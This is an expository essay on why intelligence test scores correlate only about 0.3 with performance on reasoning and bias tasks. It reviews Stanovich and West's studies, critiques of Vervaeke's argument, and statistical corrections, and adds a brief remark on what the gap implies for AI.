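# Intelligence and rationality in humans: the 0.3 correlation and what it implies for AI

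## What do psychologists mean by intelligence and by rationality?

Psychologists mostly use "intelligence", or "cognitive ability", for what IQ tests and similar tests measure. Many use "rationality" for holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting in ways that serve one's goals. People who score high on the tests tend to reason and choose somewhat better, and the most often quoted correlation is 0.3. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, in the lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, puts it at "at best 0.3" and concludes that intelligence is necessary for rationality but nowhere near sufficient. A later lecture, Vervaeke (2025), *What AI Can Never Be*, applies the distinction to machines. One could argue that if people can be intelligent without being rational, a highly capable AI need not be rational either. Whether this argument holds depends a good deal on what the two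 words mean and on how psychologists arrived at the 0.3 figure.

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures vary together across a group. To calculate it, researchers take how far each person is above or below the group average on each measure, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), multiply the two values, and average the products over everybody. If people who are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is r. An r of 1 means that the two scores rise together along a straight line, and an r of 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. A correlation describes the group and doesn't determine where any one member stands. It also can't show that one thing is necessary for another. To show that intelligence is necessary for rationality, a researcher would have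 to find that hardly anyone combines low intelligence with high rationality, and a correlation of 0.3 is compatible with plenty of such people. Vervaeke's conclusion that intelligence is necessary therefore needs some other support.

### Intelligence and g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern among mental tests, in different cultures and populations, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Some of the correlations could have been negative, for example if people who are good with words tended to be bad with shapes.

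Correlations between individual cognitive tests are modest, averaging about 0.30 according to *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025). People cite the same figure to show how different rationality is from intelligence. But because nearly all the correlations between tests are positive, factor analysis (a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables behind many related scores) yields one common factor, called general intelligence or g, on which every test loads positively. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which also summarizes the human research, reports that a full IQ test typically has 11 to 17 parts, covering memory, basic mathematics, spatial reasoning and reasoning by analogy, and that g accounts for about half of the variation in scores on them.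 Some tests also form groups. For example, Kovacs and Conway (2019) note that vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation (turning a shape around in one's mind). Psychologists therefore tend to put g at the top of a hierarchy, with verbal, visuospatial and other group factors below it.

The statistics don't establish that g is a single mental faculty that some people have more of. Kovacs and Conway (2016) propose that many tests draw on an overlapping set of executive processes, mostly ones known from research on working memory, together with processes specific to each kind of test. The overlap alone would make the scores correlate. On this account, g summarises how people differ and need not reflect a single general ability.

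### Two kinds of rationality

Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Instrumental rationality is acting to achieve one's goals as well as possible with the means one has. Keith Stanovich, the psychologist whose work underlies most of this debate, cites his colleague Ken Manktelow's shorter version in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018). In Manktelow's version, epistemic rationality concerns what is true and instrumental rationality concerns what to do. The two are connected because a plan based on false beliefs will usually fail.

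Neither definition gives anyone a score. For that a researcher needs a norm, a rule that fixes the right answer to a task whatever most people happen to reply. Logic and probability theory supply norms for belief. For action the usual norm is to maximise expected utility. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Engle (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, define rationality along these lines, as the disposition and ability to think analytically so as to maximise expected utility or follow the laws of probability. The expected utility of an action a is

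EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is how probable the person thinks each outcome is if they do a, and U(o) is how much they want it. A rational agent picks the action with the highest total.

The theory leaves U up to the person, so a single choice rarely shows that someone is irrational. Someone who takes a sure £40 over an even chance of £100 may care less about the second £50 than about the first. Researchers can, however, detect inconsistency between choices. Stanovich mentions a finding that lawyers were more likely to settle a case out of court when it was described in terms of gains than when an equivalent description used losses. The outcomes and odds are the same under both descriptions, so the expected utilities are too, and a preference that changes with the wording can't be based on them. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively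 Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, call this the axiomatic approach, which defines rationality as adherence to certain relationships of consistency and coherence. Someone with terrible goals could pass every test of this kind. The paper notes that other, broader conceptions of rationality exist.

### Four problems and their usual wrong answers

Most of the tasks psychologists use to measure rationality come from the research programme on heuristics and biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a bias is the systematic error it leads to. A typical task has a tempting quick answer that differs from the normative answer, the one that logic, probability theory or decision theory prescribes. The four tasks below, like many of the best-known ones, concern belief and inference more than action.

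Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat's price is a dollar higher than the ball's. What is the price of the ball? Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. This is the most famous problem on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), psychologist Shane Frederick's set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, report Frederick's finding that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong.

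In the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman described an outspoken, bright, single woman who had studied philosophy and, as a student, had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked which is more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the subjects chose the second option, according to *The Difference Between Rationality and Intelligence*. It cannot be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

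P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller).

Suppose that out of 100 women who fit the description, 5 are bank tellers and 4 of those 5 are feminists. The plain option is true of 5 women, and the detailed option is true of 4. But the detailed option matches the description better, and people seem to judge which option fits better instead of which is more likely. Psychologists call the error the conjunction fallacy.

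The base-rate problem takes more arithmetic. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A test always detects it in people who have it, but also comes out positive for 5 percent of people who don't. Someone picked at random tests positive. How likely is it that they have the disease? The most common answer is 95 percent. Bayes' rule, which tells how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

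P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive).

The numerator is 1 × 0.001 = 0.001. A positive result can come from a sick person or a healthy one, so the denominator is 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.05095. Dividing gives 0.0196, or about 2 percent. Among 1,000 people, one is sick and tests positive, and about 50 are healthy and test positive, so about one in 51 people who test positive has the disease. The 95 percent figure is how often the test clears a healthy person. It doesn't include the base rate, which is how common the disease was to begin with.

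The last problem is Peter Wason's card task. Four cards lie on a table showing A, K, 8 and 5. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 5, because only those cards could pair a vowel with an odd number, which would break the rule. Turning over the 8 is useless because a vowel on the back would fit the rule, and the rule doesn't mention consonants. According to *Rational and Irrational Thought*, an article by Stanovich in Scientific American, about 90 percent of people typically get it wrong. About half choose A and 8, another 20 percent choose A alone, and another 20 percent choose some other wrong combination.

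### How such problems differ from IQ items

An IQ item might require the test-taker to define a word, repeat a string of digits backwards or arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern. It can be very hard, but the test-taker usually knows what to do. Stanovich points to two ways in which heuristics-and-biases tasks differ. First, they contain a lure, an intuitive response that is compelling but wrong, so the solver has to notice the problem, hold the response back and find a better one. (In the terms of Evans and Stanovich (2013), rapid and autonomous Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which effortful Type 2 processing may or may not override.) Second, nobody tells the solver which rule to apply. A person reading about Linda can take the question to be about probability or about her character, and the task tests which interpretation they adopt.

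Another problem in the *Scientific American* article shows how much this matters. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 percent of people choose "cannot be determined", but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people can work through both cases when they know they have to, for instance when "cannot be determined" is not an option, but they mostly fail to start doing so unprompted. Stanovich explains the contrast with an old distinction in psychological testing between maximum performance (what someone can do when told to try) and typical performance (what someone tends to do when left alone). Intelligence tests lean towards maximum performance and rationality tasks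 towards typical performance.

Leaving the reading open makes the task diagnostic, but it also makes some of the errors debatable. Someone might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "a bank teller and not a feminist", since people quite often talk that way when they offer two alternatives. On that reading, picking the other option is not a mistake about probability.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak raised a deeper objection to the norms, which Vervaeke recounts. A finite mind cannot trace every implication of its beliefs or check them all for contradictions. Cherniak argued that formal logic and probability theory therefore cannot be the measure of rationality for creatures like us, because nobody could meet that standard. In Vervaeke's telling, Stanovich and Richard West replied that intelligence tests already measure how well people cope with limits on their computing power. If those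 limits caused the errors, scores on the reasoning tasks and on intelligence tests should correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation is only about 0.3. The strength of this reply depends on both sets of tests measuring what they are supposed to measure, and fairly precisely, since noise in the scores would also lower the correlation. Cherniak's objection seems weak in any case for the four problems above, since none of them takes more than a few steps.

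### Dysrationalia, and narrow and broad concepts of intelligence

Stanovich (1993), in *Dysrationalia*, coined the term "dysrationalia", modeled on "dyslexia", for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He first proposed it as a learning disability, in a learning disabilities journal. Educators at the time defined such disabilities by a discrepancy between intelligence and a specific skill such as reading. Stanovich argued that if IQ tests capture only "a thin slice" of the mental domain, there might well be other discrepancies that no one had named. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that the label invites misuse, since people can apply it to anyone whose beliefs they reject. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), Stanovich answered that the same is true of other constructs, including intelligence. The norms of rationality offer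 some protection against this misuse, because a wrong answer to the card task is wrong whatever the examiner's politics, but they offer less when the label is applied to people's opinions.

Stanovich sometimes overstates the case. In the *Scientific American* article, he writes that people with high IQs are "no less likely" to be cognitive misers, people who default to the thinking that takes the least effort. But the same article gives a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 between IQ and avoiding such miserliness, which means people with high IQs are somewhat less likely to be misers.

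Before we can speak of dysrationalia, we have to settle what "intelligence" covers. Narrow concepts limit it to what intelligence tests measure, while broad ones also include adapting to one's surroundings, practical judgement, and sometimes social or bodily skill. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* quotes the definition that most experts have accepted since the mid-1990s. Its wording is fairly broad and includes planning, learning from experience and "figuring out" what to do, all of which sounds a lot like rationality. The tests began with a more modest purpose. According to *The Looking Glass for Intelligence Quotient Tests*, their inventors wanted to identify struggling children in French public schools in order to educate them.

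Stanovich (2014), in *Assessing Cognitive Abilities*, argues for the narrow concept of intelligence, which he calls MAMBIT, "the mental abilities measured by intelligence tests". Theorists such as Sternberg and Howard Gardner, who speak of practical or bodily-kinesthetic intelligence, want to make IQ look less important, but Stanovich thinks they do the opposite. He argues that after a hundred years of testing, people hear "intelligence" and think of IQ, so applying the word to every valued skill gives IQ more prestige. It also leaves rationality without a separate name, and so leaves no reason to measure it. Others still prefer a broad concept. *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites a definition that counts the capacity to "think with rationality" as part of intelligence, along with understanding the world and making good use of resources. On that definition, a very intelligent person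 could hardly be very irrational, and it makes little sense to ask how strongly intelligence and rationality correlate.

Defining intelligence narrowly makes it reasonable to ask whether intelligent people are also rational, but does not answer the question. The handbook chapter *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) correctly notes that intelligence tests do not explicitly assess rational thinking. They do not assess the ability to learn chess or tax law either, but a test can predict a skill it does not sample. Stanovich and West acknowledge that the processes IQ tests measure might overlap almost completely with those behind rational thinking, and that data are needed to find out whether they do.

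Stanovich also offers a thought experiment, adapted from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which everyone takes a harmless pill overnight and wakes up with one more slot in working memory. Stanovich expects that people would go on using the same useless medical treatments and making the same bad investments, only faster. He may be right, but this is an intuition, and someone who thought that rationality is mostly intelligence would have the opposite one.

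This ambiguity also affects the argument about AI. The 0.3 correlation is for intelligence in the narrow sense, people's scores on a particular family of tests. People who call an AI system intelligent often mean it in a broad sense, that the system is good at reaching goals, so their claim already includes some instrumental rationality.

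## Where does the 0.3 figure come from?

When Vervaeke gives the figure of 0.3, he relies on a 2000 article by Stanovich and West about a dispute over what wrong answers mean. By the late 1990s, psychologists had run hundreds of experiments in which people's answers departed from the normative ones. Stanovich called the researchers who saw this as evidence of irrationality, and who hoped to teach people to do better, Meliorists. He called their opponents Panglossians, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. The two camps argued mostly about the answer that the majority gave. Stanovich and West instead asked which people gave the normative answer, and used correlations to choose between explanations.

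### Four defences of human reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists who doubted that people are irrational had four other explanations for the errors. Stanovich and West worked out what pattern of correlations to expect if each explanation were true.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen attributed errors in reasoning experiments to passing lapses. In Vervaeke's retelling, Cohen argues that the norms of reasoning can only come from us. People examine their own reasoning, discard the slips caused by tiredness or distraction, and write down the rules that remain. Anyone who can do this must already have the competence that the rules describe, so a wrong answer in an experiment is like a fluent speaker stumbling over a word. But such lapses are random. If they caused all the errors, someone who got the Linda problem wrong would be no more likely than anyone else to get the card task wrong, and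 correlations between tasks would be close to zero.

Cherniak blamed reasoning errors on limited computing power. The philosopher Stephen Stich made the same point, calling it "simply perverse" to fault people for not using a strategy that needs "a brain the size of a blimp". If this explanation is right, scores on reasoning tasks should correlate strongly with scores on intelligence tests.

Other critics thought the experimenters were marking the answers by the wrong norm. If so, more able people would have no particular reason to give the answer the experimenters wanted. Or participants might have read the task differently than intended and answered correctly under their own reading, as when someone takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't a feminist. The prediction here also requires assuming that more able people tend to settle on the more sensible reading.

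A determined defender of human rationality can excuse any error, because there are so many explanations to choose from. Kahneman joked in 1981 that his critics recognised only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Stanovich and West hoped that data on individual differences would make it harder to choose excuses at will.

### The 1998 studies

Much of their evidence came from work they published in 1998. In two of the experiments, with about 180 and 530 university students, they compared performance on reasoning tasks with total scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, which is closely related to g. The correlations were as follows.

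| Task | What the normative answer requires | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judging whether a conclusion follows, even when it is unbelievable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Card task | Choosing the cards that could break the rule | 0.39 | – |
| Statistical reasoning | Trusting a large survey over one vivid testimonial | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Argument evaluation | Rating an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
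| Covariation detection | Judging from a table of cases whether two things go together | – | 0.24 |
| Hypothesis testing | Not changing several factors at once in a test | – | 0.22 |
| Outcome bias | Not rating a decision higher because it turned out well | – | 0.17 |
| "If only" thinking | Not rating a decision lower because a better result is easy to imagine | – | 0.21 |

(On the last three tasks a high score meant more bias, so the original correlations were negative. They appear here without the minus sign.)

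All eleven correlations were statistically significant, and in every case students with higher SAT scores came closer to the normative answer. The eleven average 0.32, and the seven from the larger experiment average 0.29.

Stanovich and West also put the seven scores from the second experiment on a common scale and added them up. This combined score correlated 0.547 with the SAT, well above any single task. (The four tasks of the first experiment together correlated 0.53.) A combined score does better because each task has quirks that have nothing to do with the SAT, and these partly cancel out in the sum. For k standardised scores, the correlation of the sum with an outside measure is

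r(sum) = k × a / √(k + k(k − 1) × b),

where a is the average correlation of the tasks with the outside measure and b is their average correlation with one another. Here k is 7 and a is 0.286, so b must have been about 0.15 for the result to reach 0.547. If the tasks had all measured exactly the same thing, b would have been 1 and adding them up would have gained nothing. As they overlapped so little, adding them up gained a lot.

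These numbers are evidence against the view that all errors are lapses. Students who missed one item of a task tended to miss others, and Stanovich and West reported correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 between tasks, at least for certain kinds of tasks. Krueger (2000), in *Individual differences and Pearson's r*, put the range in the 1998 data lower, at 0.12 to 0.36, with an average of 0.25. Either way, the correlations are well above zero, so the errors have some lasting cause.

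The cause could also be random noise in recall rather than a wrong rule of reasoning. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports experiments in which people estimated simple probabilities. Such noise was enough to bias the estimates systematically, even if people were reasoning by the rules of probability, and the estimates closely fitted probability theory once the researchers cancelled it out. Cohen could have welcomed this result, since it means a systematic bias doesn't prove faulty competence. But noise that affects everyone equally can't explain why the same people err on several tasks. Noise could explain this if some people's memories are noisier than others', but it would then be a stable trait, which is closer to limited computing power than to a lapse.

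Limited computing power explained the errors better, but Stanovich and West concluded that it accounts for them only to a moderate extent. On every task, some students with below-average SAT scores gave the normative answer, so most of the students who missed it could probably have given it too. Even in the top quarter of the sample on ability, 55.6 percent of students committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem and 82.4 percent failed a version of the card task. Limited ability is an unlikely explanation for their errors on the Linda problem, since these students could almost certainly understand that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

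The correlation that Stanovich and West found may partly reflect effort rather than capacity. The psychologist Anton Kühberger pointed out in a reply that having more capacity is different from using it. Students with high SAT scores might also try harder on a psychologist's puzzles, and SAT scores alone can't separate capacity from effort.

### Do abler people point to the right norm?

The complaint about norms is a bigger problem for this research, because without a norm there's no rationality score to correlate with anything. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is its best-known advocate. He argued that if a probability is a frequency in a series of cases, as one long-established view holds, the laws of probability don't govern judgements about a single event. Linda is one woman, so the question of how probable it is that she is a bank teller would have no right or wrong answer. People do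 make fewer conjunction errors when asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description.

Gigerenzer also proposed a different standard, ecological rationality. As *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) summarises it, a heuristic is a kind of bet whose success depends on the environment, so it makes little sense to call it good or bad in general. Stanovich and West accepted much of this, including that overconfidence in quiz experiments comes partly from unrepresentative questions. But they replied that life also puts people into unrepresentative situations. Their example was a talented high-school musician who arrives at university, meets many others just as talented, and has to revise a confidence that was reasonable back home.

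They also found it suspicious that critics accuse psychologists of using the wrong norm only when most people give a non-normative answer. If their doubts were purely conceptual, the critics should also have questioned the norms for some tasks that most people pass.

To look beyond the majority answer, Stanovich and West borrowed Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's idea that if a principle really applies to a problem, people should accept it more readily the better they understand the problem. This can be tested by explaining the arguments to people and seeing whether they change their minds, or by comparing people who differ in ability, on the assumption that abler people understand the problem better. Some critics had already argued this way. N. E. Wetherick, who defended the usual answer to the card task, wrote in 1971 that the task would deserve investigation if the people who solved it turned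 out to be more intelligent, and that he had seen no evidence of this. The 0.39 in the table is such evidence, although not every study has found the link. *Individual differences in deductive reasoning*, by Newstead, Handley and colleagues, reports three studies in which ability predicted performance on syllogisms but was linked to performance on the card task only in the third.

Stanovich and West gave the Linda problem to 150 students, and 121 committed the fallacy. Those 121 scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who avoided it. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call large. But because the groups are so unequal in size, it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.28.

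On a version of the card task with a rule about travel destinations, the 17 of 214 students who found the normative answer had an 83-point advantage. The advantage fell to 36 points when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and to a negligible 9 points when the rule was that a manager must approve any sale over $30. Most students solved these two versions, and hardly anyone disputes how to read them. So the large gaps in ability appeared on the versions whose reading is disputed, where the abler students were more likely to favour the experimenters' reading.

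It is less clear how much this proves, because more than half of the students in the top quarter still chose the feminist bank teller. A critic could say that most able people read the question as the critic does. Stanovich and West can answer that the proportion choosing the normative answer rises with ability. Still, it seems odd to let that difference decide what a sentence means when most of the able students chose the other answer.

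The base-rate problems went the other way. On a version of the disease problem from the last section, students who gave an answer above 90 percent had higher ability than those who gave the normative answer of about 2 percent. The same happened with a problem about a taxi. In a city where 85 percent of the cabs are Green and 15 percent are Blue, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. Bayes' rule makes the probability that it was Blue

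(0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 0.41,

but the abler students tended to go by the witness and answer above 70 percent.

*Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998) tested Bayesian reasoning without requiring arithmetic. The work involved over 900 people. One task described a patient with a red rash and asked which facts a doctor needs in order to diagnose an invented disease, Digirosa. Bayes' rule requires three: how common the disease is (the base rate), how many people with it have the rash, and how many people without it have the rash. Exactly those three were chosen by 13.4 percent of participants. The 41.5 percent who asked for the base rate had no higher SAT scores than the rest, but those who asked about the rash in people without the disease did score higher than those who didn't. Philosophers have argued for years about when base rates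 matter, whereas nobody disputes the relevance of the rash rate in people without the disease.

Stanovich and West took this as a sign that the standard norm may not fit such problems, or that people interpret them differently. The second explanation seems more likely for the disease problem, because the person in it is picked at random, so the base rate applies. In later work, Stanovich and West dropped the phrase "false positive rate" and the pattern partly reversed, which suggests that the wording had confused people.

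### Krueger's objection

Krueger objected to the whole method, arguing that correlations can show which biases go together and which go with low intelligence, but can't validate a norm. People should follow the rules of probability because breaking them leads to contradictions, and this would remain true even if every intelligent person broke them. A link with intelligence might only mean that good traits tend to go together. Krueger also saw a tension in Stanovich and West's position. They used more intelligent people's answers to support the norms for everyone, but they also allowed that a norm may not apply to someone who lacks the capacity to follow it, which leaves it unclear what norm does apply to that person.

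Stanovich and West replied that they had never meant to justify the norms. They didn't doubt Bayes' rule, but wanted to know whether it applies to a particular problem as people read it, and they claimed to have only "weak diagnostic information" about that. The reply is fair, but if the evidence is weak and bears only on how people read a problem, it can't settle many of the disputes it was supposed to settle.

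How people interpret the question is a separate difficulty, which Vervaeke explains with an argument from the psychologist Jan Smedslund. To accuse someone of a fallacy, you must assume that they understood the question and then reasoned badly. But the usual way to check whether someone has understood a statement is to see whether they draw the right conclusions from it, so a wrong answer is evidence of both bad reasoning and misunderstanding. Stanovich and West agreed that psychologists need standards for what counts as a reasonable interpretation, since otherwise a strange enough one would excuse any error, but they did not have a full set of standards to offer.

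Krueger advised researchers to define rational thought independently of intelligence. This matters for the 0.3 figure too, because if a researcher drops every norm that more intelligent people fail to follow, the remaining tasks will be ones where intelligence and normative answers go together. The correlation between intelligence and rationality will then be positive partly because of how the tasks were chosen. The correlations in the table largely avoid this problem, because Stanovich and West scored those tasks by the standard norms. But the table leaves out overconfidence and the tendency to assume that other people share one's opinions, which they found had almost no link to ability.

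### From a range to one number

In 2014 Stanovich and West wrote that intelligence correlates at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, such as covariation detection, hypothesis testing and Bayesian reasoning. They added that correlations of this size leave room for substantial discrepancies between intelligence and rationality, even after corrections for unreliable measurement and the narrow range of ability among students. They did not give the corrected figures. The correlation for the 1998 syllogisms is above this range, and the one for myside bias, which they describe in the same article as virtually independent of intelligence, is below it.

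In lecture 41 of *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke has a single number and builds an argument on it:

1. People who err on one reasoning task tend to err on others. The tasks therefore share a general factor, much as the parts of an intelligence test share g.
2. Intelligence is the capacity to cope with limited computing power, and intelligence tests measure it.
3. If limited computing power caused the errors, as Cherniak held, the general factor of reasoning and g would be nearly identical.
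4. The correlation between them is "at best 0.3".
5. So intelligence is necessary for rationality, but nowhere near sufficient.

Vervaeke doesn't say how he arrived at 0.3. It is a reasonable round figure for a *single* task, since the correlations in the 1998 table average 0.32 and the midpoint of the 2014 range is 0.275. But "at best" is a mistake, because 0.3 is a typical value rather than the maximum. In the 1998 table, six of the seven correlations for syllogisms, the card task, statistical reasoning and argument evaluation were 0.36 or higher.

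There is a more serious mismatch between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is about a general factor, something that many reasoning tasks have in common. The closest result is the one for the combined score, which was about 0.55. Vervaeke compares a prediction about the combined score with a number for single tasks, which makes the gap look much wider than it was. He is also more confident about the factor than the evidence available in 2000 justified. "General factor of reasoning" is his own label, and Krueger at the time still thought better measurement was needed to determine whether such a factor existed.

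The argument against Cherniak partly survives the correction. A correlation of 0.55 is still far from 1, although step 3 would lead us to expect 1 only if both measures were free of error and the sample covered the full range of ability. Stanovich and West wrote that testing only university students had undoubtedly lowered their correlations. Vervaeke concludes that Cherniak's point is about intelligence and not about rationality at all. Stanovich and West drew the milder conclusion that limited computing power explains some of the errors on some of the tasks, and that something else has to explain the rest.

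In step 5, Vervaeke is right that intelligence isn't sufficient for giving the normative answers. The top-quarter students who failed the Linda problem and the card task are more direct evidence of this than any correlation. But a correlation can't establish Vervaeke's claim that intelligence is necessary. The students with below-average SAT scores who found the normative answers are mild evidence against it, though below average at a university may still be fairly high in the population as a whole.

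## How weak is a correlation of 0.3?

A correlation of 0.3 is fairly large for psychology, but with a correlation of that size, many intelligent people still reason worse than average. We can estimate how many by assuming a bivariate normal distribution, in which scores on both measures follow bell curves, average rationality rises in a straight line with intelligence, and the spread around that line is the same at every level of intelligence. Real scores on reasoning tasks often don't fit this model exactly, so the results are approximate.

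If we measure intelligence and rationality in standard deviations from the average, people with intelligence x have an average rationality of r × x, and their rationality scores spread around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average in intelligence, so with r = 0.3 we should expect them to be 0.6 standard deviations above average in rationality, give or take 0.954. A below-average rationality score is more than 0.6 / 0.954 = 0.63 standard deviations below the mean for people with this IQ, and about 26 percent of them score that low.

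We can also ask how often someone who is above the median on one measure is above it on the other. In the same model, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.3 this is 0.597, or about 60 percent, when guessing would give 50.

### Nine percent of the variance

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think it is actively misleading to say that a correlation of 0.3 explains "only" 9 percent of the variance. That figure comes from squaring the correlation, which gives the proportion of variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the two measures share. They illustrate the problem with a coin game. You toss a nickel and a dime and keep whichever coins come up heads. Your winnings correlate 0.447 with the nickel's result and 0.894 with the dime's. The second correlation is twice the first, just as a dime is worth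 twice as much as a nickel. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 percent, which makes it look as if the dime matters four times as much.

A correlation of 0.3 seems to be 30 percent as strong as a perfect one if we want to know how much people who differ in intelligence differ in rationality on average. But it is less useful than 30 percent suggests for guessing how rational a particular person is. Knowing their intelligence reduces the typical error of the guess from 1 standard deviation to 0.954, an improvement of less than 5 percent. Whether making one person or one machine more intelligent would make it more rational is a separate question.

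### Is 0.3 small for psychology?

The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling correlations of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large. He based these labels on impressions and, according to Funder and Ozer, later regretted them. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2016) compiles 708 correlations, each from a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). The median was 0.19, a quarter were above 0.29, and fewer than 3 percent were as large as 0.50. *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.26 across 2,442 results. Averages like these are probably somewhat too high, since journals prefer to publish significant results.

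Funder and Ozer list some useful everyday comparisons. The correlation is 0.14 between taking ibuprofen or a similar drug and pain relief, 0.26 between sex and weight, and 0.44 between height and weight among American adults. So intelligence predicts performance on a typical reasoning task slightly better than sex predicts weight, but clearly less well than height predicts weight.

But most of the results in these surveys relate quite different things, such as IQ and personality. The dispute is about whether rationality differs from intelligence, so it is better to compare reasoning tasks with ordinary mental tests. Two mental tests correlate about 0.30 on average, but a single test correlates more strongly with a total score. If a test correlates 0.30 with each of 11 others, which also correlate 0.30 with one another, it will correlate about 0.50 with their sum. Stanovich and West's reasoning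 tasks correlated only about 0.3 with total SAT scores. By this rough comparison, the reasoning tasks are less closely tied to general intelligence than a typical mental test is, unless the way they were measured lowered the correlation.

### Unreliable tests

One thing that holds correlations down is noise. A test's reliability is the proportion of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not random error. Noise in either test weakens the correlation between them, and the standard correction is

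corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suitable numbers come from Burgoyne and colleagues, who gave 331 people several reasoning tasks and ability tests. In one task, participants read, for example, that a sample contains 996 women and 4 men, followed by a description of one member that sounds like a man, and judged whether the person was more likely to be a man or a woman. Scores correlated 0.33 with scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people pick the missing piece of a pattern. The reliabilities were 0.46 and 0.81, so the corrected correlation is

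0.33 / √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.33 / 0.61 = 0.54.

Even if the two underlying abilities were identical, these two tests would correlate only 0.61, so Cherniak's explanation gives no reason to expect a correlation near 1 between the scores.

Low reliability is a common problem in this research. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, point out that questionnaires covering several biases often have only one or a few items per bias. Doubling the number of items in the task above, with items of the same quality, would raise its reliability to about 0.63 and its correlation with the matrices to about 0.39, without any change in people's reasoning.

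The correction is legitimate for questions about the underlying abilities, but not for predicting behaviour from actual test scores, which still contain the noise. It also requires that the errors on the two tests be random and unrelated, and that the reliabilities be accurate. The usual estimates of reliability can be too low when a task's items are varied, which makes the correction too large. The correction also can't fix bad questions, and Burgoyne and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about the right answer to some of their base-rate items.

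Unreliability doesn't explain every weak correlation, either. In the same study, the card task had a reliability of 0.66 and correlated 0.19 with the matrices. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only to 0.26. The task was so hard that the average score was 0.74 out of 10, which left little variation for intelligence to predict.

### Students who are too much alike

University students vary less in intelligence than the general population, because universities select them partly for it. This lowers the correlation too. Suppose that r is 0.30 among students and that the population's standard deviation in intelligence is u times theirs. The correlation in the population is then

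u × r / √(1 + (u² − 1) × r²).

If u is 1.5, this gives 0.45 / √1.1125 = 0.43. The line relating rationality to intelligence has the same slope in the population, with the same scatter around it, but intelligence varies more, so a larger share of the variation in rationality is associated with it.

This correction makes sense only for claims about the wider population, and the uncorrected figure is the right one for claims about students. The formula also assumes that the line stays straight and the scatter stays the same among people the researchers never tested. It is exact only if people were selected on the intelligence score itself, but universities also consider grades and other things that may correlate with rationality. The value of u has to come from real data, and the 1.5 here is only an illustration. Some samples need no correction. Burgoyne and colleagues, for example, recruited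 from Atlanta as well as from a university, and about half of their participants had never been to college.

### One task or many

Adding task scores together raises their correlation with IQ, as it did for Stanovich and West's combined score. If ten tasks each correlate 0.30 with IQ and 0.15 with one another, the formula in the previous section gives their total score a correlation of 3 / √23.5 = 0.62 with IQ. With twenty such tasks the correlation would be 0.68, and adding more could not raise it above 0.30 / √0.15 = 0.77.

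Real batteries of tasks give similar results. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.61 between Raven's matrices and a set of decision-making tasks. They also cite one of 0.695 between a short ability test and the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), a battery of 20 subtests by Stanovich, West and Toplak.

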